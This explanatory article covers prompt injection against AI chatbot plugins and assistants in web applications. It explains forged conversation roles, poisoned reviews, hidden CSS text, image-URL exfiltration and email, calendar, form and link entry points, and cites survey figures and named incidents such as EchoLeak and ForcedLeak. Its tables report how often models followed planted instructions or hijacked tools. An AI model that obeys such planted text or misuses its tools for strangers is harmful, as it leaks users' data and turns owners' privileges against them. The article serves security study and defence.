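# Prompt injection through AI plugins in live web applications: how untrusted content reaches an agent's privileges

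## How an AI component works inside a web application

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model, an AI system that takes in and produces text. The attacker supplies text that makes the model depart from what its developer or user wants. If the model can only chat, the damage may be limited to an embarrassing answer. But many websites and online services let their models search customer records, read mailboxes and run functions. These models also read text written by reviewers, email senders and web page authors. Through prompt injection, any of these outsiders can make the model use permissions that they don't have themselves.

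The AI component is often a plugin, an add-on that puts a language model inside a website or online service, or connects an assistant to outside data and functions. A model that can call functions, and so act as well as write, is an agent. Whether or not the model is an agent, ordinary software around it collects the text it reads and controls what happens to its output.

### What the model reads

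In this invented example, an online kettle shop has a chatbot on every page. The chatbot can search the shop's product pages, including customer reviews, look up orders, and send email from the shop's address. A logged-in customer asks it whether the steel kettle is noisy and what has happened to an earlier order.

The language model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The shop's software sends the provider a request, and the text in that request is the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. The software assembles a new context for each reply.

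| Part of the context | In the kettle shop | Who wrote it | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Be polite, discuss only the shop's products, look up only the customer's own orders | The shop's developer | System |
| Tool descriptions | What the order lookup and the email function do, and what inputs they need | The shop's developer | System |
| Conversation | The customer's questions and the chatbot's earlier replies | The customer and the model | User and assistant |
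| Retrieved text | Part of the steel kettle's product page, with two reviews | The shop and two reviewers | Depends on the application |
| Tool results | The status of the earlier order | The shop's database | Tool |

The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, and visitors normally don't see it. The model receives the tool descriptions along with it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, OpenAI inserts these descriptions into the system message in a format its models were trained on.

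The conversation has to be stored somewhere between messages because HTTP, the basic protocol of the web, treats every request separately. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 17 chatbot plugins, found three ways of doing this. Some plugins keep the history on a server, some leave it with the model provider, and others keep it in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with each new message.

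The product page and its reviews reach the model through retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The shop's software splits its documents into fragments in advance. When a question comes in, the software finds the fragments that match it best, normally without considering who wrote them, and copies them into the context. A review complaining about noise matches a question about noise very well, perhaps better than anything the shop wrote. Some plugins instead copy a whole page into the context, and a few train the model further on the site's content.

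The application labels each message in the context with a role, which indicates how much authority the message has. OpenAI (2025) set out the intended ranking in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority. The model should treat any instructions in them as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow them, as when a user asks an assistant to carry out the steps in a particular document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi compared the October 2026 revision with the earlier text and found this ranking "fundamentally unchanged".

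OpenAI reserves the "system" role for its own messages and labels the shop's instructions "developer", while Kaya and colleagues, like much of the literature, use "system" for the developer's instructions. Under either label, the shop's instructions rank above the customer's. OpenAI's guide to text generation compares the developer's message to a function in a program and the user's message to the function's arguments.

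Retrieved text fits this scheme badly because it has no role of its own. The developer can put it in a tool message, where it has the lowest rank, or give it the user role, which the Model Spec describes as a catch-all for data as well as for what the user types. The developer can also paste it into the system prompt, where a reviewer's sentence about a kettle carries the same label as the shop's own rules. The ranking is also a goal of training, and the 2025 Model Spec acknowledges that models in use did not yet fully reflect it.

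### What happens to the answer

The model returns text, and the application either shows it to the user or treats it as a request to run a function.

Replies for display usually contain Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type, links and images, which the application converts into a formatted web page. The browser requests a Markdown image from its web address as soon as the reply appears, whereas it opens a link only when the user clicks. Whoever writes the image's address can add extra text to the end, which the server receives with the request. If the kettle chatbot's reply includes an image whose address ends in a customer's order number, the owner of the image server receives that number. Software developer Simon Willison's running log, *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, recorded this weakness in one chat product after another during 2024.

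A website can limit such requests with a content security policy (CSP), a list of the domains from which the browser may load images, scripts and other resources. A CSP generally does not stop a user from following a link, and it does not apply to server-side requests, which the application's own server makes without involving the browser. Chat services such as Slack make server-side requests when they fetch a linked page to show a title and a preview in the chat.

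When the kettle shop's model receives a question about an order, it also has a description of a function that can answer it. The model makes a tool call by producing a structured message with the function's name and inputs, in this case an order number, instead of a reply to the customer. The shop's own code reads that message, queries the database, adds the result to the context as a tool message and sends the whole context back to the model. The model may then reply to the customer or request another call, such as an email to confirm a delivery date, and the cycle repeats for as long as the task requires.

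The shop's code holds the password for the order records and the connection to the mail server, and it runs what the model requests. The model has no direct access to either system, so its power depends on which inputs the developer lets it fill in. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model supply inputs that the code already knows. The kettle shop could follow that advice by taking the customer's identity from the login, and the model could then not request anyone else's order. If the developer instead let the model fill in any order number, email recipient and message, only a sentence in the system prompt would confine the chatbot to the customer's own orders.

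OpenAI's guide gives refunds for lost orders as an example of what a function might do, and the 2025 Model Spec names sending email and deleting files as actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. By contrast, an error in a text reply can be corrected in the next one.

### Three common arrangements

The kettle shop's chatbot is typical of those that small businesses add to their sites through a plugin. Kaya and colleagues describe two ways to connect such a chatbot to a model. With most plugins for WordPress, the widely used website-building software, the site's own server sends each request straight to the model provider, and the site's owner pays the provider. Other plugins work on any website and route each message through the plugin vendor's servers. The vendor deals with the provider, charges the site a regular fee and offers a control panel where the owner can write a system prompt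 or switch on functions such as appointment booking and shipment tracking. This is convenient for non-programmers, but the vendor's code determines which text goes into the context and under which role, and the site's owner may never see the finished request.

In both versions the people who talk to the chatbot are the general public. The permissions belong to the shop.

An office assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or Slack AI reverses this. Its user is an employee, and it searches the mail, chats and files that the employee may open. Willison described Slack AI in 2024 as a search over the public and private data a user can access, together with uploaded documents. An outsider cannot query the assistant but can email the employee, and the email then sits in the same searchable collection as contracts and salary lists. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed a single email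 of this kind to expose a company's data.

Users can instead link outside accounts and services to a general assistant they already have, such as ChatGPT. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2024) examined an early version of this arrangement, the plugins that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in March 2023. Each plugin's developer supplied a manifest, a short file with the plugin's name, its login method, and two descriptions of what it did, one for people and one for the model. A second file listed the requests that the service would accept. When a user enabled the plugin for the travel site Kayak, for example, ChatGPT loaded Kayak's description into the context. If the user later asked about flights, the model matched the question to the description, chose a request from the list and filled in the details. ChatGPT sent the request to Kayak's server, and the model used the response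 to write an answer.

Users logged in directly to any service that required an account, but ChatGPT handled nearly everything after that. Iqbal and colleagues point out that arbitrary third parties wrote these plugins, so users had no particular reason to trust them. The third party's text entered the context twice, first as the plugin's description and then as its response. OpenAI has since replaced these plugins with Actions, a feature with a similar structure.

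### What counts as prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 then took its input as a single string, with no roles to separate the developer's text from the user's. To build a translation service, a developer wrote an instruction to translate and added the user's text to the end. On 11 September, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that the text for translation could itself contain an instruction, and that GPT-3 would follow it instead of translating. GPT-3 still did so after he added a warning about such tricks to the developer's part of the prompt.

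Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" a day later. He took it from SQL injection, an older attack on websites that build database commands by joining their own code to whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Practical demonstrations of prompt injection followed within the week. Twitter users got a recruitment startup's bot, which answered posts about remote work, to repeat its own instructions and threaten the president.

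In all of these cases, the person who wrote the text was also the person talking to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, instead planted instructions in material that a model would later read on behalf of someone else. They called this technique indirect prompt injection. One target was the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open. Text on the page that was invisible to the user still changed the chatbot's behaviour.

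Kaya and colleagues identify three parties to the attack: the model provider and the application's developer, both of whom the application has to trust, and an untrusted party who supplies text. In direct prompt injection, the untrusted party is the user, as when a visitor gets the kettle chatbot to reveal its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the untrusted party wrote something that the model reads while serving a different person. For example, a reviewer writes about the steel kettle and includes an instruction to send email. The victim is a customer who asks an ordinary question about noise days later. The search retrieves the review, and the model requests the email.

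An injection can look harmless. A request to email an order summary to a certain address is legitimate when it comes from the customer who placed the order, but is an attack when it appears in a review. A filter that examines only the wording therefore lacks the most important information, which is who wrote the request and whom the model is working for.

Willison (2024) complained that writers often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. Jailbreaking, as Kaya and colleagues define it, involves only the model provider and a user who wants to get around the provider's safety rules. A visitor who persuades the kettle chatbot to explain how to build a weapon has jailbroken the model. If the visitor gets it to write a school essay, that is direct prompt injection, because the shop objects to essays but the provider does not. Under Willison's test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt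 Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, uses a broader definition in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. It counts jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection and includes odd behaviour that users trigger by accident. The narrower definition is more useful for web applications. A provider can try to train a model to refuse weapon instructions for everyone, but it cannot train the model to refuse to send email, because the shop wants it to send email.

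Phishing and indirect prompt injection can both arrive in an email from a stranger, but an injected email has to work on the model rather than deceive a person. An employee who could have noticed the odd address and deleted the email may never have opened it. Attackers can also combine the two. Greshake and colleagues warned that injected text could make a search assistant recommend a fraudulent website, which the user might trust more than a link in an email.

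Cross-site scripting, a long-established web attack, can also begin with a product review. The attacker puts code in the review, and if the website passes it on unchanged, other visitors' browsers run it. Websites prevent this by encoding the review so that browsers display the code as text. This encoding doesn't protect against a review that contains an instruction in ordinary English, because the browser displays the instruction correctly as text and the chatbot's model still receives it as input.

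## How untrusted text gets into the model's input

An entry point is any place where someone without privileges can write text that later enters the model's context. The kettle shop's review form and chat window are entry points, and so is an office inbox if an assistant reads it. An attacker doesn't need a software flaw to get text in through any of these, because they are meant to accept text from outsiders.

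In direct prompt injection, the attacker makes the model read the text, while in indirect prompt injection someone else does. Entry points also differ in how long the text stays in place. A chat message normally disappears with the conversation, but a product review can reach every customer who asks about the product.

| Entry point | Who can write there | What makes the model read it | How long the text stays |
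|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Any visitor | The same visitor sends a message | One conversation |
| Product review or comment | Customers, sometimes anyone | Another visitor asks a related question | Until the site deletes it and the chatbot's stored copy catches up |
| Enquiry form | Anyone | An employee asks the assistant about the enquiry | As long as the company keeps the record |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | The user asks about their mail, or a search finds a match | Until someone deletes it |
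| Calendar invitation | Anyone, or only known senders, depending on settings | The user asks about upcoming meetings | As long as the event is in the calendar |
| Link that fills in a question | Whoever made the link | The user clicks it | One conversation, or longer if the assistant saves it to memory |
| Outside web page | The page's owner and anyone who can post on it | The assistant opens the page | Until the page changes |

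### Counting the chatbots

The most detailed measurements for ordinary websites come from a survey by Kaya and colleagues, which appeared in November 2025 and at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They looked for plugins that connect a chat window to a commercial model and let the site's owner add the site's own information. A search of the WordPress marketplace returned 116 candidates, and they kept seven. The plugins they discarded included those with fewer than 50 installations and those that used a model to write articles instead of answering visitors. They used search engines and comparison articles to find ten commercial plugins that work on any website. They excluded enterprise services such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they considered less prone to the same weaknesses.

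Each plugin leaves a recognisable trace in a page's HTML, the code a browser uses to display the page. The researchers looked for these traces in Common Crawl, a public archive that periodically copies billions of web pages. The August 2024 copy covered 38.3 million registered domains, and 10,417 of them carried one of the 17 plugins. By April 2025 the number was 17,474. Most of the growth came from the ten commercial plugins, which rose from 6,883 sites to 12,208.

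A trace in the HTML doesn't prove that a chatbot is running. In September 2024 the researchers visited 200 randomly chosen sites from the list. Of these, 195 were online, 180 still had the trace, 162 displayed a chatbot, and 125 had a chatbot that answered. Thirteen of the chatbots that didn't answer had run out of OpenAI credit. If the same share held for the whole August list, about 6,500 of the 10,417 sites had a working chatbot. The site counts below are of sites that carry a plugin's code, whether or not the chatbot works.

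The survey also missed some chatbots, because it covered only 17 plugins and could not detect chatbots on website builders such as Wix, which often handle the chat on their own servers. The sites it found were mostly small, but 783 ranked among the million most popular domains, and the list included local governments, universities and international airports.

### Forged conversation history

Eight of the 17 plugins kept the conversation history in the visitor's browser. When the visitor asks a third question, the browser sends the first two questions, the chatbot's two answers and the new question, each labelled with a role. The plugin passes this list to the model as part of the context.

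Because visitors control what their browsers send, they can alter one of the chatbot's earlier answers before the request goes out, or insert an answer it never gave. Kaya and colleagues found that none of the eight plugins checked whether the conversation history was genuine. The model could therefore receive a conversation in which it seemed to have already agreed to what the visitor was about to ask for.

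Seven of the eight plugins also accepted forged messages in the system role. The shop's real system prompt remained in the context, but the visitor's message carried the same label, so the model could treat it as equally authoritative. This worked with OpenAI's models, which allowed system messages anywhere in a conversation. Anthropic's and Google's models accepted only one, at the top, and a request with a second usually produced an error. Forged answers in the assistant role worked with all three providers.

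The site's owner had little chance of noticing forged messages, because the plugins' dashboards did not show them and listed the chatbot's original greeting even when the visitor had removed it from the request. Owners who used one of three WordPress plugins could have found the forgery by checking their model provider's logs. The weakness went unnoticed for nearly two years, even though security researchers had reported more than ten conventional web flaws in each of the two most popular WordPress plugins.

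In August 2024, the eight plugins ran on about 8,000 sites. The largest, with about 4,000, fixed the problem by December 2024 by moving the history to its own server. The other seven ran on roughly 3,800 sites in August 2024 and about 5,700 in April 2025. One WordPress plugin accounted for well over half of those sites on both dates, and an automated check found a working chatbot on only 53% of its sites. The number of chatbots that a visitor could still deceive in this way was therefore probably well below the number of sites.

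Before the fix, the researchers used the weakness to try to extract system prompts from chatbots on 300 random sites with the largest plugin. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. At least one attempt succeeded on 219 sites, or 73%.

The researchers had no originals to compare the answers with, so they counted an answer as a leak if it contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot. The jump from 1% to 56% reflects both the forged roles and a difference in wording, since the forged messages falsely claimed a maintenance mode and the plain request did not. In separate laboratory tests, the same group kept the wording nearly constant and still found a clear advantage for forged roles.

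Few of the prompts were worth stealing. About three-quarters were close copies of published templates, and nearly all told the chatbot to refuse unrelated questions. A forger also works inside their own conversation, so other customers are not directly affected. The danger to the site's owner grows with what the chatbot can do. A forger can get free use of a model that the owner pays for even if the chatbot only writes text, and if it can also send notifications or look up orders, the forger can try to misuse those functions too.

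### Reviews in the chatbot's knowledge base

A site owner usually sets up a chatbot by letting the plugin's scraper, a program that collects text from web pages, go through the site. Kaya and colleagues ran these scrapers on test pages containing product descriptions and customer reviews. The scrapers mainly removed the HTML and kept all the visible text. Fifteen of the 17 plugins collected the reviews with the rest of the text, without marking them as written by strangers.

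To measure how often this happens on live sites, the researchers picked 100 online shops with working chatbots from the largest plugin. Of these, 41 allowed reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots about something in a review, such as why a customer had complained about a product. Thirteen answered with details that only the review contained. That is 13% of all the shops and 36% of those that displayed reviews, and the second figure is more useful to an owner whose shop has a review section.

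The method was cautious, because the researchers planted nothing and asked each chatbot at most five questions. Some chatbots refused to discuss individual customers, so reviews may have reached more of them than the 13. The sample covers only one plugin, and it shows that a path existed but doesn't show that anyone used it. In an earlier poster, *Wild Chatbots*, the same group (Landerer, Martinez and colleagues) checked 28 sites and reported one example of poisoning, which hints at actual misuse, and two more sites at risk. The poster gives no details of the poisoning.

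Reviews are the most obvious route, but Kaya and colleagues also list guest blog posts, wiki pages, support threads and social media feeds that a site displays. Extraction software that tries to keep only a page's main content doesn't reliably remove such material. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a study of how attackers could tamper with language models' training data, simulated replacing user comments on web pages with short texts. A widely used extraction tool kept about 72% of the inserted texts.

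After the scraper collects a review, the plugin adds it to the model's context as a message. Of the 15 plugins, seven inserted retrieved text as system messages, four as assistant messages and three as user messages. Only one used a tool message, which has the lowest rank.

The evidence for these roles is stronger for some plugins than for others. For the WordPress plugins, the researchers could read the finished requests in OpenAI's logs. They could not do this for most of the commercial plugins, so they configured their own test chatbot to answer questions about its input, asked it which role the product text had, and took the majority answer across five products. This is weaker evidence than a log, although the method gave the right answer in the researchers' own tests whenever the model answered the question.

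Many plugins scrape a site again only at intervals, so a review that the owner deletes can remain in the plugin's stored copy until the next scrape. The owner may not know there is anything to delete, because only two of the plugins recorded in their dashboards which text the chatbot had retrieved. The others showed only the customer's harmless question and the chatbot's strange answer. If a plugin instead copies the visitor's current page into the context, a new review reaches the model as soon as the page displays it.

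### Mail, invitations, forms and links

Personal and office assistants have entry points that belong to the user instead of a website. Email is the most exposed of these because almost anyone can send the user a message. In December 2025 OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent, a ChatGPT flaw found by the security company Radware. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, an attacker could email someone who had connected a mailbox to ChatGPT and hide instructions in the message in white or zero-size type. If the user later asked ChatGPT to read the email, ChatGPT could follow the hidden instructions. An assistant that searches the whole mailbox may also find the attacker's email while answering an unrelated question. The researchers who found EchoLeak wrote their email to match many different searches.

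Calendar invitations can also carry untrusted text into the model's input. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistant that plant text in the title of an invitation or the subject line of an email. The text has no effect until the user asks about upcoming meetings or new mail. Google Calendar users can limit who can put text in their calendar by choosing whether to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have accepted by email. The known-senders option still admits invitations from anyone with whom the user has previously exchanged mail.

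A public form can carry a stranger's text into a company's internal records. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, offers a form that businesses put on their websites to collect enquiries from potential customers. The form's description field accepted 42,000 characters and, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, saved the text in the customer database. When an employee asked Salesforce's AI agent about the enquiry, the agent retrieved the text and could follow instructions in it. Noma Security found the flaw and named it ForcedLeak. Salesforce has fixed it, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* puts its severity at 9.4 out of 10.

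This case is harder to avoid than the scraped reviews. A shop can leave reviews out of its chatbot's knowledge base, but an assistant for sales staff has to read what potential customers write.

An attacker can use a link to write the user's own message. Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot, accepted a question as part of a web address, so clicking the link opened Copilot with the question already submitted. The security company Varonis showed that such a link could contain an attacker's instructions. The attack, called Reprompt, needed one click on a genuine Microsoft address, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version. Text from a link is more dangerous than text from a review in one respect, because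 it takes the place of the user's request, which the model is supposed to obey.

Text from a link can also outlast the conversation if the assistant has a memory, which stores notes for later conversations. Some companies already exploit this for marketing. In 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 different prompts that 31 companies had attached to "Summarize with AI" buttons and links. PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems* reports that some of them were instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first in future. The user sees a summary, and the added note can influence recommendations weeks later. A variant of ZombieAgent used ChatGPT's memory in a similar way.

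A single product can have several entry points, some better protected than others. In March 2026 the security company Rein Security examined the shopping assistant in an unnamed major retailer's mobile app. The chat window had a filter meant to restrict conversations to shopping. The app's search box also led to the assistant but had a weaker filter, and Rein used it to submit instructions that the chat filter would have been more likely to block. The assistant also fetched pages from outside websites to compare products, so the owners of those pages could get text into its input. Rein says it eventually ran its own code on the retailer's systems.

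That account, reported in SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, comes from Rein, a vendor that set out to show that filters on a model's input and output are not enough. Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check the claims. Rein also says the retailer had not fixed the flaws by 16 July 2026, four months after Rein reported them. The part about the search box is the most plausible, since developers often add AI to an existing feature without carrying over the feature's safeguards.

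### What people see and what the model receives

An owner who looks at a page may miss planted instructions, because the model often receives different text from what a person sees. A browser displays a page's words according to its stylesheet, which sets their colour, size and position. A simple text extractor ignores the stylesheet, so it also collects words that the stylesheet hides. *PhantomLint* (2025), which describes a tool for finding hidden instructions, lists several ways to exploit this difference. An attacker can give text the same colour as the background, make it transparent, cover it with an image, or place it far outside the visible page.

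In September 2026 Adrian Saxton tested this on an AI system that he runs at home. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes the test page, a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants. One was a visible note. The other five were in white text, a block hidden by the stylesheet, a one-pixel element, an HTML comment, and an image's alt text (the description that screen readers use). The extractor dropped the comment and the alt text, but passed the visible note and the other three hidden instructions to the model as ordinary page text. The model recognised all four as untrusted and followed none of them. The test shows clearly which text reached the model, but one page on one home system is weak evidence of how often models obey such instructions.

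Saxton's extractor discarded HTML comments, but other software passes them to the model. Programming assistants on GitHub, a website where developers share code, usually read the raw text of a discussion, including HTML comments, which GitHub never displays. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, code proposals and replies, and found hidden text in 4.9 million (3.4%). Nearly all of it was in HTML comments. Hidden text is not necessarily an attack, since many programs and templates leave hidden notes for ordinary reasons.

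A developer's tests in Arcjet's *can ai assistants actually read your documentation* found that some assistants handle a page more like a browser, applying stylesheets and removing hidden elements before the model reads it, while others behave quite differently. *PhantomLint* mentions a similar difference with PDF files, where a common extraction tool ignores hidden content that ChatGPT can still read. An owner who wants to know what a model receives therefore has to inspect the finished context, but most of the chatbot plugins in Kaya and colleagues' survey did not show it.

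For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and two co-authors searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, along with two other sources, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions to AI systems. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, and 87% overall were invisible to visitors. More than half were in response headers, fields that a server sends before the page itself. An extractor that keeps only the page's text discards these headers, so it would prevent many of the planted instructions from reaching a model.

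In the Common Crawl part of the collection, site operators wrote 81% of the instructions, contributors such as job advertisers wrote 18%, and users who posted comments wrote 2%. A shop operator's text is legitimate input for the shop's own chatbot but untrusted input for an assistant that visits the shop on a customer's behalf.

Planted text often stays online for a long time. Khodayari and Acharya checked archived copies of pages that carried an instruction in October 2025. They found that 77% of the copies from six months earlier and 66% of those from a year earlier already contained one. This method favours long-lived instructions because it misses pages whose instructions were removed before October 2025. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in the pages' visible structure had gone, for instance because a job listing had expired.

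The format in which a model receives a page also affects whether it follows instructions planted there. Khodayari and Acharya gave 13 models pages with real planted instructions and asked for a summary. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with HTML. They attribute the difference to HTML showing that a passage was hidden, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence on the page. This explains only part of the difference, because the HTML was often too long for the models, and about a fifth of the HTML trials ended in an error.

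An application can clean a page before it stores the text. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how much this helps, using 6,200 imitation social media pages and four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their cleaning methods included removing hidden elements from the HTML and standardising the characters, which removes invisible ones that can disguise an instruction. The last column of the table adds a rule that the model must cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer.

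| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | Hidden elements removed | Characters standardised | Both, with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden element | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Outside the visible page | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Text with invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

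Each percentage is the share of questions for which the model followed the planted instruction. The percentages are much higher than Khodayari and Acharya's, but Guo and Wei wrote their instructions for the test and used small or older models, so the differences between columns are more informative than the percentages themselves. Each form of cleaning worked against the tricks it was designed for and did almost nothing against the others. Alt text reached the models in this test, unlike in Saxton's.

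Cleaning can only remove text that differs from ordinary writing. Guo and Wei found that about half of the attacks that still succeeded were visible instructions in the body of the page.

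## Why the model obeys text it should only read

Cleaning the input can't remove an instruction that looks like ordinary writing, so a model that reads reviews or email will sometimes read instructions from strangers. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which ranks instructions by their source, the model should treat these as information rather than follow them. Models usually do, but they learned the ranking from examples, and no other part of the system enforces it.

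### One sequence of tokens

The provider's software joins the system prompt, the customer's question and the product review into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one to the end, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Roles are also tokens in this sequence, short markers that show where each message begins and whose it is.

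In the kettle shop, the developer's rule about looking up only the customer's own orders is therefore in the same sequence as a reviewer's instruction to send email, and both can affect every word of the reply. The shop wants the review to affect the reply, because a customer who asks about noise wants to know what other buyers heard. The model has to use the information in the review while ignoring any instructions addressed to the model, and the two can look alike. A reviewer's advice to descale the kettle every month is an instruction that a good chatbot would pass on, and a sentence about emailing an order summary somewhere can have the same grammar.

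Developers train models to treat system, user and tool text differently. In a method called the instruction hierarchy, as Kaya and colleagues describe it, the developer trains a model further on conversations in which a user tries to override the system message and the model refuses. After many such examples, text behind a system marker influences the model more than text behind a user or tool marker. This is a tendency, like replying in the language of the question. By contrast, a website's login check refuses every request that lacks the right password, and a programmer can read the code to see why.

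The training also makes the protection depend on the markers. Kaya and colleagues point out that changing a single token, from "user" to "system", gives a stranger's message the developer's authority. The model was trained to resist users who contradict the system message, but not to resist attackers who write system messages. The forged conversation histories in the chatbot plugins exploited this gap.

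### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection is a similar problem, and web developers now have a reliable remedy for it. The attack works when a website joins a visitor's words, such as a search term, to its own command in SQL, the language of databases. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's words separately. The database fixes the structure of the command first and treats the words only as a value to look up, so the defence works for any input, including new kinds of attack.

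In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the resemblance between the two attacks is dangerous. A database already distinguishes the instructions it executes from the data it stores, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model has no such distinction because it only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, training models to rank instructions and marking passages as data are all attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, as SQL injection does.

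David C worries that experienced web developers misunderstand the risk because they assume it works like SQL injection. Someone who expects an equivalent of the parameterised query may buy a product whose vendor claims it stops prompt injection, then connect the model to functions that are safe only if the claim is true. He advises distrusting any such claim. He also recalls that SQL injection dates from the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after databases had become central to many websites. Better defaults made the attack rare only after about a decade of leaks.

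The argument concerns current models, and David C hedges the prediction about future ones. Someone might yet design a model with a separate channel for instructions, but a review would still have to influence its answer, so the designers would need to decide which kinds of influence to allow. Database designers don't have to make that decision, because the words in a search box should change only which products match.

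### What the roles are worth

Kaya and colleagues measured how much protection the roles give. They built a copy of a typical plugin chatbot, loaded it with 35 product pages from a water bottle company, and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They based three system prompts on ones they had found on real websites. The plain prompt told the chatbot to act as a sales agent and respond positively. The hardened prompt also forbade tasks unrelated to that job, and the strictest prompt forbade writing code as well. The researchers ran every combination of model, prompt and role ten times.

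In a task hijacking attack, a visitor tried to make the sales chatbot write a short computer program. In a tool hijacking attack, the attacker targeted a function that the chatbot used to notify staff on a particular Slack channel when a visitor mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make the chatbot post a web address of their choice to a company-wide channel instead, which could start a phishing attack.

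| Attack | System prompt | Attacker's text in system role | In assistant role | In user role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task hijacking | Plain | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| Task hijacking | Hardened | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Task hijacking | Hardened, coding banned | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Tool hijacking | Plain | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| Tool hijacking | Hardened | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| Tool hijacking | Hardened, coding banned | 60% | 71% | 37% |

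Each figure is the average share of runs that succeeded. The system column covers only the five OpenAI models and the other two cover all 11, so comparing across a row is slightly unfair. Among the OpenAI models, task hijacking under the plain prompt succeeded in 98% of runs from the system role, 52% from the assistant role and 0% from the user role. The instruction hierarchy worked well against an attacker confined to the user role, but badly against one who could choose the role label.

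The stricter system prompts stopped task hijacking from the user role entirely and made it much less common from the other two roles, but they did nothing against tool hijacking. These prompts forbid tasks outside the chatbot's job, such as writing code, but sending notifications is part of that job. The attacker changed only the notification's channel and content, which a rule against unrelated tasks does not cover. The rules for the notification function were in a separate block of instructions, which the researchers left close to the plugin's default. Tightening that block helped more, although it did not end the attacks.

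Tool hijacking from the assistant role rose from 48% to 71% as the prompt became stricter. Much of the rise came from a few models that changed their behaviour almost completely. Attacks on GPT-4.1, for example, went from succeeding in 0 of 10 runs to succeeding in all 10. The researchers used one main wording for each attack, so the result is weak evidence that strict prompts generally make tools less safe, but it does show that an owner can't assume a strict prompt will make them safer.

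The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. Under the plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the three Gemini models followed the tool hijacking instructions from the user role in all 40 runs, while the other seven models followed them in one run out of 70. Against a site using one of these chatbots, this particular message would therefore have worked nearly every time or almost never, depending on the model, rather than 37% of the time.

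### Retrieved text in different roles

The same researchers tested indirect prompt injection with a comment on a product page, meant to make the chatbot search the web for a competing brand and show the customer the results. When a customer asked about the product, the plugin retrieved the comment along with the rest of the page. The researchers varied where the plugin put the retrieved text.

| Where the retrieved text went | Plain prompt | Hardened | Hardened, coding banned |
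|---|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 41% | 35% | 32% |
| Separate system message (OpenAI only) | 38% | 24% | 24% |
| Assistant message | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| User message | 31% | 38% | 35% |
| Tool message | 13% | 6% | 9% |

The tool role was the safest because providers train their models to give it the least authority. The attack still succeeded in 6% to 9% of runs with the hardened prompts. These successes were all against GPT-4.1 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, with none against Anthropic's models.

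A tool message's low rank doesn't make the model ignore it, and an agent that ignored tool messages would be useless. If the kettle chatbot looks up an order and finds that it is late, the result should affect its next step, which might be a call to the delivery company's tracking service. The planted comment was also meant to influence the next tool call. The model had to determine whether that influence was legitimate, and the role marker could make one answer more likely but couldn't guarantee it.

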